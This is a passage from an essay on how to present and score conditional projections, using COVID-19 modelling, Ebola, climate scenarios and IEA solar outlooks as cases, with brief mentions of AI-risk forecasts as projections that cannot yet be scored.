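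The Inquiry's secretary replied the same day in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Connah, 2026). He accepted that "established" was "too definitive" and said that the Inquiry had introduced stronger checks on the statistics in its summaries. It would also publish his letter beside the report. On the two sets of measures, he answered that the paper by Knock and colleagues had not made the point clear, as the regulator had also acknowledged. That explains how the mistake happened, but the 23,000 is still an estimate for a different policy from the one in the summary.

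Connah has a better case when he says that Hallett based her conclusion about timing on all the evidence she heard, not on one model. Humpherson had said he wasn't questioning that conclusion.

Two academics at Oxford, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, did question it. According to Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, a GB News article, they accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact after it had criticised ministers for confusing forecasts with scenarios. They have a point. (The article quotes the Inquiry as writing that an earlier lockdown "would have resulted in" 23,000 fewer deaths. The sentence the regulator objected to, with its "has established", was stronger.)

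They also complained that the modelling was not a peer-reviewed, replicated study in a scientific journal. It did appear in a peer-reviewed journal, though they are right that a single model is weak support for such a precise number. Heneghan is not a neutral critic, since he was among the scientists at a meeting Johnson held in September 2020 to hear dissenting views. Knock and colleagues had an advantage over the modellers of March 2020, because they could fit their model to what had happened in the first wave before estimating what earlier measures would have changed. Anyone who thinks the lockdown came too late, or was unnecessary, is relying on a similar estimate, whether or not it comes from a model.

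### Experiments on readers

In May and June 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 American adults to test how they reacted to different ways of presenting Covid models. Cornell's announcement, *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), reports that messages stressing the most alarming projections raised support by 21% for using models to guide policy. Most of the gain came from people who knew less about science.

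Criticism of the models lowered support for them only when it came from an unexpected source. Reading a quotation from Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, disparaging the models reduced people's support for using them to guide reopening by 13%, and also reduced their support for science in general. Republican criticism had little effect overall, probably because people expected it, though it made Democrats more supportive of the models (Dolan, 2020, *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*).

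The 21% gives officials a reason to drop the condition when they want people to act. Dropping it may do harm later, since Kreps and Kriner also found that reversals in projections could weaken the gain or even reduce trust in science. But their experiments measured opinions within a survey, so they can't show whether the gain outweighs the loss over the months it takes for a real projection to look wrong.

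Other researchers have found a similar effect when a government changes its message. In early April 2020, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey showed 1,900 Americans the CDC's latest projection of Covid deaths, and reminded a random subset that President Trump had earlier played down the danger. The people who were reminded were less likely to change their own estimates in response to the projection, and they trusted the government less. The inconsistency might have caused this, or people might just have disliked the reminder.

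An apparent reversal can damage a forecaster's credibility as much as a real one. Readers who saw headlines about Ferguson's "revision" from 500,000 deaths to 20,000 had good reason to think he had changed his mind, though both numbers came from the same table.

Scientists might worry that adding a condition will make them sound unsure and reduce trust in them. The evidence on admitting uncertainty is mixed. Kreps says in Cornell's announcement that politicians and journalists can acknowledge it without undermining confidence in science. Dolan reports that messages acknowledging uncertainty persuaded people less than alarming ones did. He also reports that Kreps suggested scientists should avoid dwelling on uncertainty and describe a model as a simplification and a best estimate. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) report in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends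 on belief–evidence consistency* that the effect on trust depends on whether the evidence fits what people already believed. They expected uncertainty to put people off when those people already agreed with the evidence.

A prediction can be conditional and still certain. An engineer can be completely sure that a dam will fail if nobody repairs it. A scientist who fears sounding vague could therefore drop some of the hedging and still keep the "if".

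People can reason about unmet conditions when they have the facts they need. In experiments on "if" statements, people who knew how likely the outcome was if the condition held tended to judge the statement by that probability, even after learning that the condition was false. A headline that gives only a death toll omits both the condition and the probability. Many readers can't supply them from memory either. The British survey *Public awareness of and opinions on the use of mathematical transmission modelling* found that 46% of the larger of its two respondent groups (about 500 people) said they knew too little about how modellers' work had been used in the pandemic.

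Keeping the condition in view creates another problem, because people tend to overestimate how likely a particular outcome is under a given condition. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) found that this tendency persisted even when people were prompted to think of other possible outcomes. Projections from simulations avoid the problem at least in part, but an expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe "if nobody responds" may not.

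No participants in these studies read a conditional projection, learned that the condition had not been met and were then asked whether the projection had failed. That would be a simple experiment. Half the participants could read the condition in the same sentence as the number, and the other half a paragraph later.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the main projections on the points that matter for judging them. For Report 12 it considers only Sweden.

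| Projection | Condition | Did the condition hold? | What else changed | Could anyone rescore the model? | Did the authors invite people to read it as a forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report 9: 510,000 deaths | No controls, no voluntary precautions | No | Vaccines, new variants | Yes, but with an R0 chosen afterwards | Partly, by writing "we predict" |
| Report 12: Sweden | Same as Report 9 | No, largely because of voluntary caution | Vaccines | Only roughly, from the fatality ratio | Not much |
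| England's Omicron wave | Plan B only, no extra caution | The policy part did, the behaviour part didn't | Christmas holidays | Partly | Partly, when SAGE gave a minimum of 3,000 admissions a day |
| Ebola: 1.4 million cases | No further measures or changes in behaviour | No | The estimated share of unreported cases | Yes for Liberia, but with inputs inferred from the case counts | Partly, when officials stressed the highest figure |
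| Hansen's Scenario A | Emissions keep growing as before | No | A large volcanic eruption | Yes, from separate estimates of forcing | Yes, when Hansen told senators it was "business as usual" |
| RCP8.5 | No climate policy, fast population growth, heavy coal use | No | Much cheaper solar and wind power | The climate response, but not the emissions path | Partly, by calling it a "conservative" business-as-usual case |
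| Cotra's AI takeover | Companies race and take only obvious precautions | Too early to tell | – | No | Slightly, with the phrase "best-guess default" |
| *AI 2027*'s race ending | The company decides not to slow down | Too early to tell | – | No, though people can score the dated events before it | Yes, by aiming for "predictive accuracy" |

At least part of the condition failed in all six of the older cases, so the modellers could answer a critic by saying that their projection was conditional, however good or bad their models were.

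### When "it was conditional" is a good answer

This defence is fair if the authors stated the condition beforehand, the condition clearly didn't hold, and the model performs well when given what actually happened. Hansen's 1988 projections come closest to meeting these tests, since using the actual forcing removes more than half of Scenario B's error, but the defence doesn't cover the rest.

The defence is weaker for the CDC's Ebola projection. The CDC stated the condition, and it didn't hold, but treatment units and safer community care explain only about half of the gap between projected and actual cases in Liberia. Part of the rest comes from errors in the model, which the condition doesn't excuse.

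When a forecaster states the condition matters, because she can add one to almost any forecast after it fails. An economist who wrongly predicts a boom can always say that she meant "unless something unexpected happens". The AI Futures Project agreed on its condition only in 2026, so a government pause would be a weaker excuse for its older forecast dates than for its newer ones.

Ferguson can't defend his forecast of 20,000 deaths under a lockdown by saying its condition wasn't met, because the lockdown happened. SPI-M-O can use this defence for only half of its condition, since people became more careful but the government added very few restrictions. A condition must also be clear enough that people can agree on whether it was met, and Yudkowsky and Soares's "anything remotely like current techniques" is too vague for that.

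Critics and defenders both often neglect the requirement that the model do well with real inputs. If a coding error had made the Imperial team project 5.1 million deaths in Great Britain instead of 510,000, the no-intervention condition would have been just as clear, and still unmet. The 510,000 figure is more believable because later estimates of the fatality ratio and R0 were close to the team's inputs, and slightly above them.

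*Performative paternalism*, a philosophical paper on models that change what they describe, points out that when a doctor tells a patient what will happen if he acts in a certain way, the patient's decision doesn't affect whether the doctor was right. But the doctor has usually seen other patients who ignored the same advice. In March 2020 no epidemiologist had seen a modern country do nothing about Covid-19. Modellers in that position have to rely on checks of the model's parts, so they have more reason than a doctor to publish those checks.

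### Conditions that could never hold

Some conditions are certain not to hold, such as the assumption that nobody takes precautions while hundreds of thousands of people die. The defence "people changed their behaviour" would then be true whatever number the modellers had published, so it is no evidence for that number.

Such a projection can still be a useful starting point, just as a physicist can work out how fast a stone would fall without air and then allow for the air. It becomes a problem when someone uses it to choose between policies without making any such allowance. *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* complains that governments based most of their responses on projections of this kind without properly checking the models against reality. That is too sweeping for Report 9, whose argument for suppression rested on its mitigation scenarios,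 but it is reasonable to demand that models be checked. An adviser who wants a government to act on a projection can't adequately defend it later just by saying that it described a hypothetical world.

Whether a condition is impossible can depend on the period. "No change in behaviour" might be nearly true for the first two weeks of an epidemic, before many people have died, but impossible over the next six months. Modellers could therefore defend the early part of such a projection and give up the rest. Critics could also test the early part, because the condition roughly holds only then.

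### The International Energy Agency and solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises its mostly wealthy members on energy, has used the same defence for projections that were much too low. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* sets out several scenarios. In the main scenario of the 2010 edition, the world has about 180 gigawatts of solar panels by 2024. The world reached that amount in early 2015 and had roughly 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The IEA raised its numbers in later editions, but for years it kept projecting that yearly installations would level off, while they continued to grow.

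The IEA has replied to critics that its scenarios are not forecasts. The main one showed what would happen if governments carried out the policies they had already announced. The IEA stated this condition beforehand, and it was not met because governments did more than they had announced. China, for example, introduced a national subsidy for solar power in 2011. When governments keep strengthening their policies, a scenario that holds policy fixed will come out too low almost every time, so a long run of low projections doesn't prove that the model was bad.

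But new policies can't easily explain the whole error. The world had about 40 gigawatts of solar panels at the end of 2010. To reach 180 by 2024 it needed to add only

(180 − 40) / 14 = 10 gigawatts a year

on average, and it had added about 17 in 2010 alone. The scenario therefore implied that installations would drop well below their current level and, on average, stay there for 14 years. Some European governments were cutting their subsidies, so a temporary fall was plausible. A fall that lasted so long would have required solar power to remain uncompetitive even as it got cheaper.

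The fall in prices was itself partly a result of policy. As a rule of thumb, solar panels get about 20% cheaper each time the world's total capacity doubles. Going from 40 to 180 gigawatts takes about 2.2 doublings, and going from 40 to 2,000 takes about 5.6:

1 − 0.8^2.2 ≈ 39%

1 − 0.8^5.6 ≈ 71%

A forecaster who missed the new policies would therefore also have missed much of the fall in prices, and could fairly blame both errors on the condition. But panel prices fell by around 90%, so they would have been wrong about prices even if they had assumed the right amount of solar power.

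The agency also publishes five-year forecasts for renewable energy, which try to predict what will happen, and these were repeatedly too low as well. In 2022 alone, the IEA raised its forecast by almost 30%, partly because the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had led to new policies. If fixed policies had been the only problem with the scenarios, the forecasts should have been much more accurate.

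A full test would rerun the IEA's model with the policies that governments went on to adopt, which outsiders can't do without the model. Until someone does, we can't know how much of the error is explained by the defence that "it was a scenario". The agency also made the misreading more likely by calling this its central scenario. An investor in 2010 who wanted to know how much solar power to expect would naturally have looked at that one.

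### Publishing a projection

The easiest improvement is to put the condition in the same sentence as the number. The Imperial team could have written, "If neither the government nor the public did anything, about 510,000 people would die, but we don't expect that to happen." A journalist could still remove the condition, but would have to do so deliberately. Summaries and press releases need the same care as the main text, since far more people read them. The Inquiry's main text included "could have", but its summary material left it out.

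Authors should replace a label such as "business as usual" with a description of what the scenario assumes. Definitions also help if readers can apply them later. *Weighted ensemble learning outperforms statistical, machine-learning, and deep-learning models for varicella forecasting*, a 2026 study of chickenpox in the Chinese city of Nanjing, calls its estimates for 2024 and 2025 forecasts because they were checked against real cases, and its estimates for 2026 and 2027 a "conditional projection". This is unusually careful, but the condition is that "historically embedded dynamics" continue, and it will be hard to tell in 2028 whether they did. Authors should say what to measure to find out, such as how many people got vaccinated or how much they reduced their contacts.

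Planners also need a forecast, and they will use the projection as one if nobody gives them anything better. SAGE published both in December 2021, and its short-term forecast did much better than its scenarios for the peak. *Mathematical modelling for pandemic preparedness in Canada* describes a similar practice at the country's public health agency, which published a forecast of the epidemic's current course and short-term scenarios for tighter or looser restrictions.

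A longer-range forecast requires a probability for each condition, which modellers may be badly placed to estimate. Graham Medley told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the government hadn't given its modellers key information about its policies, according to openDemocracy's *Government's pandemic modellers 'weren't given key policy information'*. In such cases the government could supply the probabilities itself, or at least tell modellers which options it has ruled out.

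Authors should also include a scenario with a partial response, because responses are usually partial. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the guide to a commercial forecasting tool, describes how the tool estimates each outcome twice, once with the condition met and once without. Two estimates are better than one, but neither would have fitted Sweden in 2020, where the response was partial. Steven Riley's drafts of March 2020 were more useful in this respect because they included a middle case in which transmission fell by a quarter.

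Finally, someone has to be able to rerun the model. That means keeping the code and the original inputs, and saying in advance which data will replace the assumptions. Rice and colleagues could test Imperial's model only because its code and input files were public.

### Scoring one

A critic should first find the condition in the original paper and check whether it held. If the paper gave several scenarios, the critic should choose between them by comparing their assumptions with what happened, before looking at the deaths or temperatures. Michaels did the opposite when he kept only the hottest of Hansen's three curves. Even an honest choice can mislead, because Howerton and colleagues found that scenarios with less realistic assumptions often scored better. It is safer to score all the scenarios and report how much the result depends on the choice.

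The next step is to rescore the model with actual inputs, preferably ones measured independently of the outcome. Greenhouse gas levels meet this standard, but the CDC's estimates of how many Ebola patients were isolated don't. If the inputs were estimated from the outcome, a good fit shows only that the model could have produced that outcome.

An assessment should divide the gap between projection and outcome by cause, with a range for each part. "Between a fifth and two-fifths too sensitive, with the rest due to slower growth in greenhouse gases" is a more useful verdict on Scenario B than "right" or "wrong". It is best to avoid percentage errors against the final death toll, since they make a projection look worse the better people respond to it.

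Forecasts should be scored separately from projections, and the forecasts everyone has forgotten should be included. The forecasts from Recchia and colleagues' experts, SAGE's forecast for New Year and Ferguson's figure of 20,000 are all better evidence of how well epidemiologists predicted events than the 510,000 projection is. When the condition was not met and nobody recorded the inputs, as may well happen with warnings about AI, a critic has no sound way to score the projection and should leave it unscored.
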